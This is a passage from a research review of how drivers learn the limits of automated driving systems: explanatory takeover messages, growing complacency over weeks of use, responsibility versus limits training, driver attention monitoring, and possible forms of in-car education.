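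Averaging a driver's takeover times can hide a slow first takeover. Suppose a driver's first takeover is one second slower than the next eight, which are all equally fast. The average of all nine is then only 0.11 seconds slower than the later takeovers, and the first is 0.89 seconds slower than that average. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 80 feet in 0.89 seconds. A carmaker that used the average to decide how much warning to give would underestimate the time needed by a driver who had never taken over before.

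In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people took part under more than one condition, and Zhang and colleagues advise caution because repeated trials shorten response times. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Simulators could lengthen response times, since drivers who know they cannot get hurt have less reason to hurry.

If a driver takes over only once every few months, the benefit of practice depends on how much of it lasts between takeovers. Yao found that drivers could generally maintain their performance for a week after training, which is encouraging but far short of several months. Frank and Kluge's students made far more mistakes starting up a wastewater plant after two weeks without practice. Taking over a car is simpler, so the skill should fade more slowly, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

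Between takeovers, a driver whose car handles everything for months also becomes used to not being needed. In *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles* (Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary, 2021), eight people rode in a car with Level 4 automation on a Swedish test track twice, a week apart. They could let the car drive or drive it themselves, and it dealt with roadworks, slow traffic and a junction. They were exhilarated the first time. The second time, they relaxed sooner, looked away from the road more and found it easier to concentrate on activities such as reading.

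Eight people are too few to estimate how large this change usually is, and a Level 4 car does not rely on its driver to take over. Level 3 automation also allows drivers to look away. But Andersson and colleagues make a good case for testing people more than once, because a short first session captures the effects of novelty as well as normal behavior. Repeated takeovers in a laboratory keep drivers expecting another, whereas a driver on the road may go fifty drives without a takeover request and spend them mostly practicing leaving the driving to the car.

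## Do messages that explain each takeover teach drivers the limits?

A driver can get better at takeovers without learning why they happen. Suppose the car asks her to take over in thin fog because it can't handle the sharp curve ahead. If she blames the fog, she will be wary the next time it's foggy but not at the next sharp curve in clear weather. A car that explained each takeover could correct this mistake. In a Japanese experiment, drivers who heard such explanations knew the limits better afterwards and crashed less often when the car failed to request a takeover. But they learned the limits and took the test in one two-hour visit, so we don't know how long the knowledge would have lasted.

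### The cause first, the reason later

Matsuo and colleagues designed a voice system for a Level 3 car that splits the explanation into two parts. The takeover request, spoken twice, gives the cause: "Thick fog, take over!" Five seconds after the driver has dealt with the situation and switched the automation back on, a second message explains that the car has trouble recognizing lanes and vehicles when the fog is too thick to see more than 40 meters ahead.

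Delaying the explanation keeps it from interfering with the takeover. The takeover request comes ten seconds before the automation reaches its limit and switches off. In Japanese, the request takes four seconds to say and the reason takes ten, so if the car gave both together, the message would still be playing when the driver had to be in control.

Another solution is for the car to explain the takeover earlier. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, had 23 drivers play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove them toward a construction zone. Fifteen seconds before they reached the zone, a beep signalled them to take over. In some drives, the car also gave a spoken explanation of several sentences, straight after the beep or 15 seconds before it. Drivers preferred advance notice and explanations to a beep alone. However, a car can explain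 a takeover in advance only if it detects the problem early enough, while it can explain almost any takeover afterwards.

In the experiment, drivers who heard the reasons switched the automation back on about 35 seconds after taking over, so the reason came about 40 seconds after the event. On real roads, the delay could be long enough to make the reason useless. A driver who takes over near her exit and drives the rest of the way herself would not hear it until she next used the automation, perhaps the following day.

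In a 2018 study by Wright and colleagues, which Matsuo and colleagues cite, naming the cause ("crosswalk ahead") made young drivers more likely to avoid a crash than a plain instruction to take over did. Unlike a crosswalk, fog comes in degrees, and a driver who hears only "fog" does not learn how thick it has to be before the car needs help. Matsuo and colleagues therefore added the reason.

More informative requests may also speed up the response, though perhaps only slightly. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026), 45 people watched videos of a car driving and pressed a button to change its lane or speed. They responded about 40 milliseconds sooner when the cue indicated which change they would have to make. At 80 kilometers an hour, a car travels less than a meter in that time. The advantage shrank from 50 to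 37 milliseconds when an unrelated word task interrupted them after the cue, as a phone call might. The cues indicated the action but not the cause of the request, and pressing a button is much simpler than taking over a car.

### Fourteen trials

The two limits that mattered in the experiment were that the simulated car could not handle curves with a radius of less than 230 meters or visibility of less than 40 meters. (A smaller radius means a sharper curve.) Japanese regulations set 230 meters as the minimum radius for a road designed for 80 kilometers an hour, the speed at which the car drove. Visibility of less than 40 meters is a common definition of thick fog, and at that speed the car covers 40 meters in 1.8 seconds.

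Matsuo and colleagues randomly divided 45 people who had never used automated driving into three groups of 15. One group heard only "Take over! Take over!", the second also heard the cause, and the third heard the cause and later the reason. All of them first read a manual that gave the exact figures for both limits. It also described limits that never came up, such as icy roads and tunnel entrances. They then practiced with the simulator and drove 14 trials in the same order.

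| Trials | Visibility | Road (curve radius) | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 9 | Thin fog | Sharp curve (160–180 m) | Yes, because of the curve |
| 2, 4, 8 | Thin fog | Slight curve (280–330 m) | No |
| 3, 5, 7 | Thick fog | Slight curve (290–320 m) | Yes, because of the fog |
| 10 | Clear | Sharp curve (150 m) | Yes, because of the curve |
| 11 | Thick fog | Straight | Yes, because of the fog |
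| 12 | Clear | Slight curve (330 m) | No |
| 13 | Thin fog | Straight | No |
| 14 | Clear | Sharp curve (150 m) | Should have come, but failed |

Each of the first nine trials combined fog with a curve, so a driver who got a takeover request could not tell from that trial alone which of the two had caused it. Drivers could work out the cause by comparing trials. For example, the car handled thin fog on a slight curve, so if it then requested a takeover in thin fog on a sharp curve, the curve must have been the cause. Even the drivers who heard only "Take over!" therefore had enough evidence to discover both limits, but they had to reason it out while driving, whereas the other drivers were told the cause in the message.

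By the end of trial 13, every driver had received four takeover requests for sharp curves and four for thick fog. In the last trial, the car approached a sharp curve without issuing a request. The automation switched off when it reached its limit, and a driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. A roadside sign gave the curve's radius, so a driver who knew the limit could recognize the danger in time.

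### More knowledge and fewer crashes

After the last trial, the drivers took a 13-question test on whether the car could drive itself in each condition from the first 13 trials.

| | Request only | Cause | Cause and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Hit the guardrail | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

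(Some drivers who acted late still avoided the guardrail, because they had those 1.5 seconds.)

All three differences in test scores were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the evidence was weakest for the difference between the group that heard only the request and the group that also heard the cause (*p* = 0.047). The number of collisions also differed significantly across the three groups (*p* = 0.044). The collision rate was 40 percentage points lower among drivers who heard the reasons than among those who heard only the request, but the groups were so small that the margin of error is about 28 points.

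Whether adding the reason to the cause helps much is less certain. Drivers who heard both took over significantly earlier than those who heard only the request (*p* = 0.005), but not significantly earlier than those who heard only the cause (*p* = 0.07). The difference in collisions, one crash against six, was also not significant (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.08). The difference in early takeovers, 12 against 5, favors the reason more clearly (*p* = 0.03, before any correction for multiple comparisons). The reason probably does help, but a larger experiment could easily find a smaller benefit.

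Hearing only the cause raised test scores but made almost no difference in the last trial. Drivers in this group had a median score only one point below the top, yet ten of the 15 acted late. The reasons, which gave the figure of 230 meters each time, may have prompted drivers to watch for the roadside signs, but the experiment did not record where they looked.

Matsuo and colleagues' test may also have made the groups' knowledge look more alike than it was, because its questions describe the conditions in words as well as figures, for example "Sharp curve (R=180 m)". Someone who had learned only that the car cannot handle sharp curves and thick fog could get full marks without knowing either figure. No curve in the experiment had a radius between 180 and 280 meters, so drivers never had to apply the exact limit.

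Drivers can also score low on this test by underestimating the car. The correct answer to eight of the 13 questions was that the car could not cope, so a driver who gave that answer every time would score 8. A driver who knew the limit for curves but believed that the car could not handle any fog would score 9, the median of the group that heard only the request. Such a driver would be too cautious in fog, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The published results give only total scores, so they do not show how many drivers made this mistake.

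Across all 45 drivers, those with higher test scores tended to take over earlier in the last trial, but the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.58). Part of it may reflect the difference between the groups, since drivers who heard the reasons both scored higher and acted earlier. Drivers also took the test after the failed request, and one question described the same conditions, so those who had just hit the guardrail had a strong hint about the answer.

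The extra messages did not significantly increase the workload that drivers reported on a standard questionnaire at the end of the session (*p* = 0.43). However, a single rating for the whole session could easily miss a few demanding seconds during each takeover. Matsuo and colleagues also did not report how quickly drivers responded to the eight requests that worked, so the experiment does not show whether naming the cause helps with an ordinary takeover.

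### The pilot

An earlier, smaller experiment gave similar results. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Driver’s Comprehension of ADS’s System Limitations*, put two groups of ten drivers through the same 14 trials. One group heard only the request, and the other heard the cause and the reason. Their median scores were 8 and 13 out of 13, respectively. The group that heard the explanations also took over significantly earlier when the request failed (*p* = 0.009). Five drivers in the request-only group crashed, compared with one in the explanation group, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

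The pilot could not separate the effect of hearing the cause from that of hearing the reason, so the later experiment added a group that heard only the cause. The 45 drivers in the later experiment may include the 20 from the pilot, since the two experiments share an ethics approval number and the drivers' ages are similar. If they do, the pilot does not independently confirm the later findings.

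### A failed request is a hard test

The last trial resembles Level 2 driving more than normal Level 3 driving, because the driver has to notice the limit without a signal. Many drivers in Itoh's experiment with undetected traffic cones failed to notice it, but nobody had told them which objects the car might miss. By contrast, the drivers who received explanations from Matsuo's system had heard four times that it had trouble with sharp curves.

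They were also free to watch for the curve. None had a side task, and in the pilot Matsuo and colleagues asked drivers to relax and look ahead. A Level 3 driver is allowed to watch a film, and she could hit the guardrail because she missed the sign, even if she knew the system's limit. The results therefore show how much knowledge helps drivers who are already watching the road, and they probably overstate how much it would help those who are not.

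The final curve also had the same radius as the one in trial 10, so drivers who acted early may have recognized the scene from a few minutes before. Recognition would not explain the difference between the groups, because all of them had driven trial 10, but it is unclear whether the explanations would help on a different kind of road. The experiment included no failed request in fog, where there is no sign to read.

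A car could instead show drivers what it currently detects, so that they don't have to remember its limits. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that failed six times without warning. Depending on the group, a windshield display showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, both, or neither. When the car missed a pedestrian, for example, there was no box around her, or the planned path ran straight through her.

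The boxes improved drivers' self-rated awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path did most to increase their trust. Greater awareness seemed to account for better takeovers. Such a display can reveal a failure that no manual lists, but only if the driver notices that a box is missing, which is harder than noticing one that appears. The experiment did not test whether drivers would know more about the system's limits once the display was off.

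### Feeling informed and being informed

Explaining takeovers can make drivers feel that they understand the system, but that feeling does not show that they do. Matsuo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler in which forty drivers each went through three takeovers. For half of the drivers, the car explained each takeover 14 seconds after the request. These drivers felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Overall, the explanations did not change how much drivers trusted the automation or how readily they accepted it, although trust fell after the takeover for roadworks.

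Körber and colleagues did not check whether the drivers' understanding was correct. Their explanations gave the cause of each takeover but not why the system could not handle it. A driver who hears "there were roadworks" may think she understands what happened and still not know whether the car can handle the next roadworks. If she becomes more confident without learning anything, she will resemble the confident but poorly informed owners in Carney's study.

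Matsuo and colleagues tested drivers' knowledge but not their trust or confidence. After the pilot, they planned to study whether takeover requests lead drivers to over-trust the automation, but they did not measure this in the later experiment. Their results show that explanations can increase understanding, and the other experiment shows that explanations can increase the feeling of understanding, but neither shows whether the two rise together in the same driver.

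The effect of explanations on trust seems to depend on how the car gives them. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a Level 3 simulator experiment with 64 drivers that compared a basic interface with an explanatory one before, during and after the drivers' task. Unlike in Körber's experiment, the explanatory interface greatly increased trust. It did not make takeovers significantly faster, but it made them steadier, with 58% less deviation in steering angle. The experiment did not measure what drivers knew about the limits, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

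### Better knowledge, much the same driving

In the experiment most similar to repeated education, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*) invited 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 to a Level 2 simulator once a week for three weeks. The drivers all began with a tutorial on four situations in which the automation might suspend itself: bends, traffic jams, fog and worn lane markings.

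Half the drivers then used a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. The others had a display that warned them as the automation approached a limit. A yellow cloud on the instrument panel grew and turned red, while a message gave the cause and the right action, such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". Sounds and steering-wheel vibrations signalled when the automation had suspended itself. These warnings came before or during the event, whereas the reasons given in Matsuo's study came afterwards.

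Monsaingeon and colleagues tested the drivers' knowledge and driving in the first and last sessions. The table compares the warning display with the basic one.

| Situation | Knowledge of the automation | Driving after the automation suspended itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Better on one of three questions | No significant difference |
| Traffic jams | Better on one of three questions | No significant difference |
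| Fog | No significant difference | Closer to the center of the lane |
| Worn-away markings | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The display improved drivers' knowledge in some situations and their driving in others, but never both in the same situation. In fog, drivers with the warning display stayed about 0.3 meters from the center of the lane on average, compared with 0.43 meters for those without it. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers noticed the cloud on the display out of the corner of their eye and responded without reading the message. If so, the display alerted them but taught them little. The message was on screen for only about 3 seconds in fog, compared with 8 seconds in traffic jams and 20 seconds before bends, so drivers may not have had time to read it. A spoken explanation given once the road is quiet again avoids this problem.

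The improvement in knowledge is itself uncertain. Two of 12 questions showed a significant advantage for the warning display. If it had no effect at all and the questions were independent, the chance of getting two or more such results would be

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.12,

or about one in eight. That calculation also counts results that favor the basic display, so the true chance of two in this direction is lower. Even with the warning display, drivers scored only 3.6 out of 10 in the last session on whether ACC can brake enough to match any vehicle ahead. Most were still closer to believing that it could, after a tutorial and three weeks of warnings.

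Practice improved driving more reliably than the display did. Where the lane markings had worn away, drivers in both groups strayed an average of 1.42 meters from the center of the lane in the first session and 1.07 meters in the last. Their driving in bends also improved. The warning display did not speed up this learning.

The warning display raised workload from 16 to 22 on a scale that goes up to 60, although workload fell with practice in both groups. Trust also rose more among drivers who had the display, though they mostly drove no better than the others. Matsuo's messages may have avoided the extra workload because the longest one came after the takeover, but the two experiments differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

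### What one visit cannot show

Matsuo and colleagues interpret the high scores of drivers who heard the reasons as a sign that the explanations had a more lasting effect than the manual. Many drivers who heard only the request got several questions wrong, although they had read the same manual. But nobody tested them straight after they read it, so they may have forgotten the two limits during the session or never picked them out from the others in the manual. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated explanation teaches drivers the limits, but it does not show that explanation prevents them from forgetting.

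The drivers had last heard about sharp curves only a few trials before the takeover request failed. To test retention, the researchers would have to bring them back after several months, and only some of them should keep hearing explanations in the meantime. The drivers should also vary more in age, because all 45 were between 22 and 28, and Zhou's experiment found that older drivers gained less from experience with takeovers.

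Drivers would also hear the explanations much less often on the road, and might forget most of one before hearing the next. But each would come just after the takeover it explains, which probably makes it easier to remember than a line in a manual.

Messages given only after a takeover can explain only the limits that a driver has encountered. Drivers in Beggiato's study tended to remember those limits anyway and to forget the ones they had not encountered, which these messages would not cover.

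## What does a single briefing leave undone about over-trust and complacency?

A driver may know what her car cannot do and still be looking at her phone when she needs to take over. Matsuo's drivers had no such distraction, but on real roads many drivers watch less as they get used to Level 2 automation. In one field study this happened within a month, although every driver had started with an hour and a half of personal instruction. Teaching drivers about their responsibility seems to work better than teaching them more limits, but there is also a good case for having the car check whether they are watching.

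### Knowing, trusting and watching

Over-trust is trusting automation more than its ability warrants. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it has worked well so far. Drivers can do either even when they know the system's limits. A driver may correctly tell a researcher that ACC can miss a stationary truck but, when asked whether she worries about this on her way home, reply that it has never happened to her. Complacency shows only in what she does, such as reading a message while the car steers.

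Over-trust and complacency often go together, but a driver can trust the car far too much and still watch the road out of habit. Another may judge the risk accurately and pick up his phone because he is bored. The true/false tests that most researchers use would detect neither problem.

A briefing can help when over-trust comes from a false belief, as it presumably does for the confident owners with weak knowledge in Carney's study. It helps less when drivers already know the facts. In a survey for her doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) found that among drivers who had already used driver assistance, knowing the systems' limits had no significant effect on trust or on how much they intended to rely on the systems. The survey should have detected a strong link, though it could easily have missed a weak one.

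### How trouble-free driving wears attention down

Suppose a driver starts using Level 2 automation on her commute. For the first few days she watches the road closely and nothing goes wrong, so her effort seems wasted. Then she glances at a message, and the car stays in its lane. The next glance is longer, and after a few weeks she is reading whole conversations, though she never decided that the car can drive itself.

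A driver who looks away also misses the evidence that might make her watch the road again. Suppose the car drifts slightly in its lane once every 20 miles and then corrects itself, and only someone watching the road would notice. A driver who watches 90% of the time sees about 45 of the 50 drifts in 1,000 miles. If she watches only 60% of the time, she sees about 30. The car now seems to drift a third less often, although it drifts as often as before.

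Dangerous failures are too rare to correct the habit. Suppose there are two a year, and the driver avoids a crash only if she happens to be watching. If she looks away 10% of the time, the chance that she is watching on both occasions is 0.9², or 81%. If she looks away 30% of the time, it is 0.7², or 49%. Her risk at each failure has tripled, yet about half of such drivers would get through the year unharmed and could take this as proof that the habit is safe. (These figures are invented. Real drivers also choose quiet moments to look away, which protects them from hazards they can foresee but not from a limit that arrives without warning.)

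One theory of why people behave like this, risk homeostasis, holds that drivers accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behavior to stay near it. On this view, a driver who feels safer will allow herself more distraction. If the theory is right, a briefing changes her behavior only while it makes the drive feel risky, and that feeling would have to last through months of uneventful commuting. More recent theories give less weight to perceived risk, and one of them focuses on trust in the system instead.

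### Six sessions with Level 3

Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, observed the early part of this process. They invited 31 drivers to a simulator on six days, for about eight hours of driving in total. The drivers could switch the Level 3 automation on and off as they liked, and could bring something to read or eat. The car issued a takeover request fifteen seconds before a system limit, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The comparison below leaves out two long, monotonous drives designed to study tiredness.

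| Share of time with the automation on | Session 1 | Session 4 | Session 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a side task | 68% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Doing a side task that used the hands | 32% | 59% | 63% |
| Looking at the road | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Drivers also reported more trust and less stress, and felt safer. Most of the change came by the fourth session, and trust then fell slightly. They used the automation about 90% of the time it was available, from the first session to the last, so growing trust affected what they did while the car drove rather than how often they let it drive.

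Drivers' sense of understanding the system hardly changed. After both the first and last sessions, they strongly agreed that it had been obvious why the takeover requests occurred. This was only their impression, since nobody tested their knowledge, but it suggests that people can pay less attention without becoming more confused about the system's limits.

Calling these drivers complacent would be unfair, because Level 3 automation allows drivers to look away, the researchers had told them so, and the simulated car always alerted them when they needed to take over. Their takeovers also did not get worse. In every session, they looked at the road within a second of the request, on average, and took back control after three to four seconds. Experts who watched the videos rated only one takeover as critical, in the first session. But 15 seconds is a long time to take over and the situations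 were easy, so a decline in readiness could have gone unnoticed.

Growing trust may not fully explain the side tasks either. A driver who got bored in the first session had good reason to bring a book to the second. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether trust led to the side tasks, though they think it likely.

The habit becomes dangerous if a request fails, as in Matsuo's last trial, or if drivers carry it over to Level 2. Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues (2020), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, point out that one trip may involve both levels, such as Level 3 on the highway and Level 2 in town. A driver who has rightly spent half an hour reading would then have to start watching the road again, even though the car still steers itself.

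### A month with Level 2 on real roads

Drivers using a Level 2 system are never allowed to look away from the road for long. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers' attention changes over a month of everyday use. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an early study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, the likelihood that a driver would appear disengaged more than doubled over the first month.

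*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 people in three groups, who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, on than when driving unassisted. Two of the groups did so more in the second two weeks than in the first. The third group was highly distracted throughout, for more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

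The third group seems to have had no careful phase at the beginning, which complicates the account of gradually growing trust. By the time this group drove, Volvo had updated the lane centering and the attention alerts, and the researchers had begun to recruit only frequent highway drivers. Reagan and colleagues suspect that the highway driving explains the difference. If they are right, some drivers become inattentive because the road is easy and familiar, and a briefing that warns them against slowly growing complacency would come too late even on the first day.

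The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports an experiment in which drivers had a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it. This may mean that people pay more attention when they have to supervise the car. After about six weeks of use, however, drivers paid less attention on undemanding roads.

Regular users report the same tendency. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 people who used systems from General Motors, Nissan or Tesla. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving unassisted. Many of them presumably knew they were supposed to watch the road.

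### Ninety minutes of training, then Autopilot

The most detailed field evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a 2020 Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used Level 2 automation. Each driver first had 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and then an hour of training on the road, far more than most buyers get.

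The car judged the driver's attention with a sensor in the steering wheel that registers turning force. If the sensor detected none for a while, the car alerted her with a small icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If she still did nothing, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
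| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car reacted seriously. Drivers let more alerts start but stopped them before the unpleasant stages. From the first week to the fourth, the share of time around first-stage alerts that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers who let go of the wheel again after an alert did so about a second sooner.

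The 26% rise in first-stage alerts understates the change. In the first week, most alerts went to people who were holding the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor to notice. Multiplying the rates by the shares in the table gives about 50 alerts per 1,000 miles with both hands off in week 1, and about 190 in week 4. Meanwhile, alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140. (This is a rough estimate, because the researchers could not see the hands in nearly a fifth of cases.)

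Some details fit less well with the idea that drivers were being cunning. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel got no quicker at putting one back, taking 2.8 seconds in both the first and the last week. Sixteen alerts ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the alert began. Some of these drivers may have missed the icon, or not understood that they had to turn the wheel slightly.

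A thorough introduction did not stop the drivers in this study from taking their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road within a month. The training may still have helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison and untrained drivers might have behaved worse. The researchers analyzed only the seconds around alerts, so they could not show how attention changed over whole trips. With only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, the numbers could also be quite different in another sample.

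Drivers also changed quickly. Mueller and colleagues noticed a marked change after the first week, and Metz's drivers changed most over their first four sessions. To prevent the habit, a message about watching the road would need to come within days, sooner than the two or three weeks that research on forgetting suggests for reminders of the system's limits.

### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

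Training can tell drivers to watch the road without listing what the system cannot do. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared training that taught the limitations of driver assistance systems with training that stressed the driver's responsibility while using them. The two did not differ in how much drivers knew afterwards or how much they intended to rely on the systems. Both lowered trust in situations where the systems may not work, which is where trust should be lower.

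Intentions are a weak guide to what people do with a phone within reach, so the next experiment, which measured behaviour, was more informative. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports a simulator study in which some drivers learned about the automation's limits, some learned about the driver's responsibility and some had no training. All of them drove with an attention monitoring system and had a side task that could distract them.

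| Measure | Result for responsibility training |
|---|---|
| Glances of 3 seconds or more at the side task, with no cue that trouble was coming | Fewer than with limits training or no training |
| Time to take over | Faster than with limits training, similar to no training |

Drivers who learned the system's limits did not benefit, and they took over more slowly than drivers who had learned nothing. Perhaps they were trying to work out whether the situation was one of the limits they had been taught. The finding conflicts with the Iowa experiment, in which better-informed drivers reacted sooner, although that experiment did not assign drivers to groups at random. It is surprising that learning true facts would slow drivers down, so someone should repeat the experiment that found this before carmakers stop teaching limits.

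The advantage of responsibility training is also narrow. Drivers who received it looked away for long periods less often when nothing hinted at a problem, which is when complacency is most dangerous, but they did not take over faster than drivers with no training. DeGuzman and colleagues also found that drivers spent more time looking at the cues that trouble was coming in events the training had covered, so a few concrete examples may still be worth including. Zhang, Kim and Brennan's results loosely fit these findings, since drivers who had learned about over-trust and distraction held their lane more steadily than those who had gained the most knowledge.

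Another objection to long lists of limits is that they put people off using the system. Beggiato's simulator experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since trust grew with use even after his over-critical description. A long list could still deter an owner from ever trying the system. But Mueller and colleagues describe Level 2 systems as convenience features whose net effect on safety still needs assessment. Until someone shows that these systems prevent crashes, an owner who leaves hers switched off loses some comfort but may be no less safe.

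### Can reminders correct over-trust, or must the car?

The case against relying on reminders is that over-trust grows out of experience, and a message has little effect compared with hundreds of uneventful miles. In the experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, even a real failure left drivers' trust in ACC unchanged. Drivers can also stop paying attention to messages, just as their vigilance fades. If the car tells a driver every Monday to watch the road and nothing ever happens, she will soon dismiss the message without reading it. Something similar happened with Autopilot's alerts, which drivers came to clear routinely with a nudge of the wheel.

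Monitoring responds to what the driver is doing at that moment, so it also reaches drivers who know all the limits and ignore them. In the Tesla study, the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, and only one lockout happened in the fourth week. Mueller and colleagues suggest that alerts should start earlier, escalate faster and adapt to drivers who keep setting them off, but they have not tested this.

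But a car can only enforce the behavior it measures. IIHS president David Harkey says that if a car counts a nudge of the wheel as attention, drivers will learn to nudge the wheel. Some of Mueller's drivers nudged it with a knee. The first-stage alert also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because its icon was on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before this alert and 56% during it.

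Drivers should find it harder to satisfy a camera that tracks their eyes than a steering sensor, but the Model 3s in the study did not use their cameras this way. No car on the market can detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Many systems also do far less than is already possible. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many vehicles do not adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road or ready to take control, and many give alerts too late or too weakly.

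The automation's design can also encourage drivers to stay involved. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let her steer along with them. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), people used to the first kind were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. The study compared owners of different cars, who may have differed in other ways too. Still, switching off when the driver steers is a poor way to teach her that she is in charge.

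At Level 2, monitoring and design look better suited than reminders to keeping a driver's eyes on the road from minute to minute, but reminders can support them. The drivers in the 2024 simulator study already had a monitoring system, and training about responsibility still reduced their long glances away from the road. Such training may also help drivers understand why the car keeps alerting them. Nobody has yet shown that the reduction in long glances lasts for months, or that repeating the message renews it. Czupi and Shi (2025) observe in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* that how users learn their role has been studied much less than the systems' technical requirements.

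Driver monitoring can do less at Level 3. The car can detect whether the driver is awake and in her seat, but it can't require her to watch the road, because the system is designed to let her look away.

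## What would repeated education in the car look like, and does anyone require it?

A car could teach its driver about the automation's limits while she is parked, give spoken lessons on a quiet stretch of road, or quiz her before she switches the automation on. It could also remind her of a limit when there is fog ahead, or explain what a software update has changed. In an American road study, most drivers listened to short spoken lessons when the car offered them, but the researchers did not test what they learned. China has come closest to requiring repeated education. A mandatory standard that takes effect there in January 2027 covers user training. The draft would have required the car to confirm after every start that the driver had completed the training, but would not have required her to repeat it.

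### Five ways to teach in the car

| Form | When it comes | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson while parked | Before or after a drive, or while charging | Explanations that need pictures | The driver usually wants to set off |
| Short spoken lesson | On a quiet stretch of road | One limit at a time | Competes with the road for her attention |
| Quiz before activation | At first use, then at intervals | Rare limits and false beliefs | She can guess, or tap until it goes away |
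| Reminder triggered by weather or road | Shortly before the limit matters | Fog, low sun, sharp bends on the map | Cannot cover what the car cannot foresee |
| Notice after a software update | Before the first drive with the new software | Limits that have changed | May reach only one of the car's drivers |

A carmaker could combine all five, which might take a driver ten minutes over six months. Suppose she collects her car in April. Before she first uses the automation, a lesson in the parked car covers her role and a few examples of limits. Two or three weeks later, a question on the screen tests whether she thinks ACC will always detect a motorcycle near the edge of the lane. She answers yes, so the screen shows why it might not, and the question appears again a month later. In August, an update changes how the car behaves in bends, and she sees a notice about the change before she sets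 off. In October, fog is forecast on her route, and the screen shows a reminder that ACC does not work well in it.

Only the quiz can show whether the driver knows the limit, because the other forms give her information without testing whether she has learned it.

Some of these ideas came up at a one-day workshop at the University of Wisconsin in May 2023. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2024) summarizes the discussion. The 21 participants suggested reaching drivers at several points in a car's life, such as service appointments and charging stops, and not only at the sale. They also proposed videos after a drive, lessons based on which systems the driver has used, and "just-in-time" training that gives people information when they need it. They asked whether education could reach drivers within the first few hours, before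 bad habits form. Mueller's Tesla drivers changed their behavior markedly after one week, so early lessons make sense. But the workshop collected opinions without testing the ideas, and only two participants came from industry.

### Lessons on Interstate 81

Greatbatch and colleagues wanted to know what kind of training drivers would use voluntarily. They first considered a booklet, a video to watch while parked, a live demonstration, and interactive lessons to use while driving. Owners in their focus groups disliked the idea of a live demonstration, for example by dealership staff, so the researchers dropped it and tried the other three on the road.

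Their 61 drivers were 25 to 55 years old and had used Level 2 automation no more than three times. The drivers thought they were helping to evaluate an electric car. The researchers had covered the badges of a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E, described it as a prototype and given its Level 2 system an invented name. They asked each driver to use the system on a 107-mile round trip, mostly on Interstate 81 in Virginia. They mentioned that training was available but did not tell anyone to use it.

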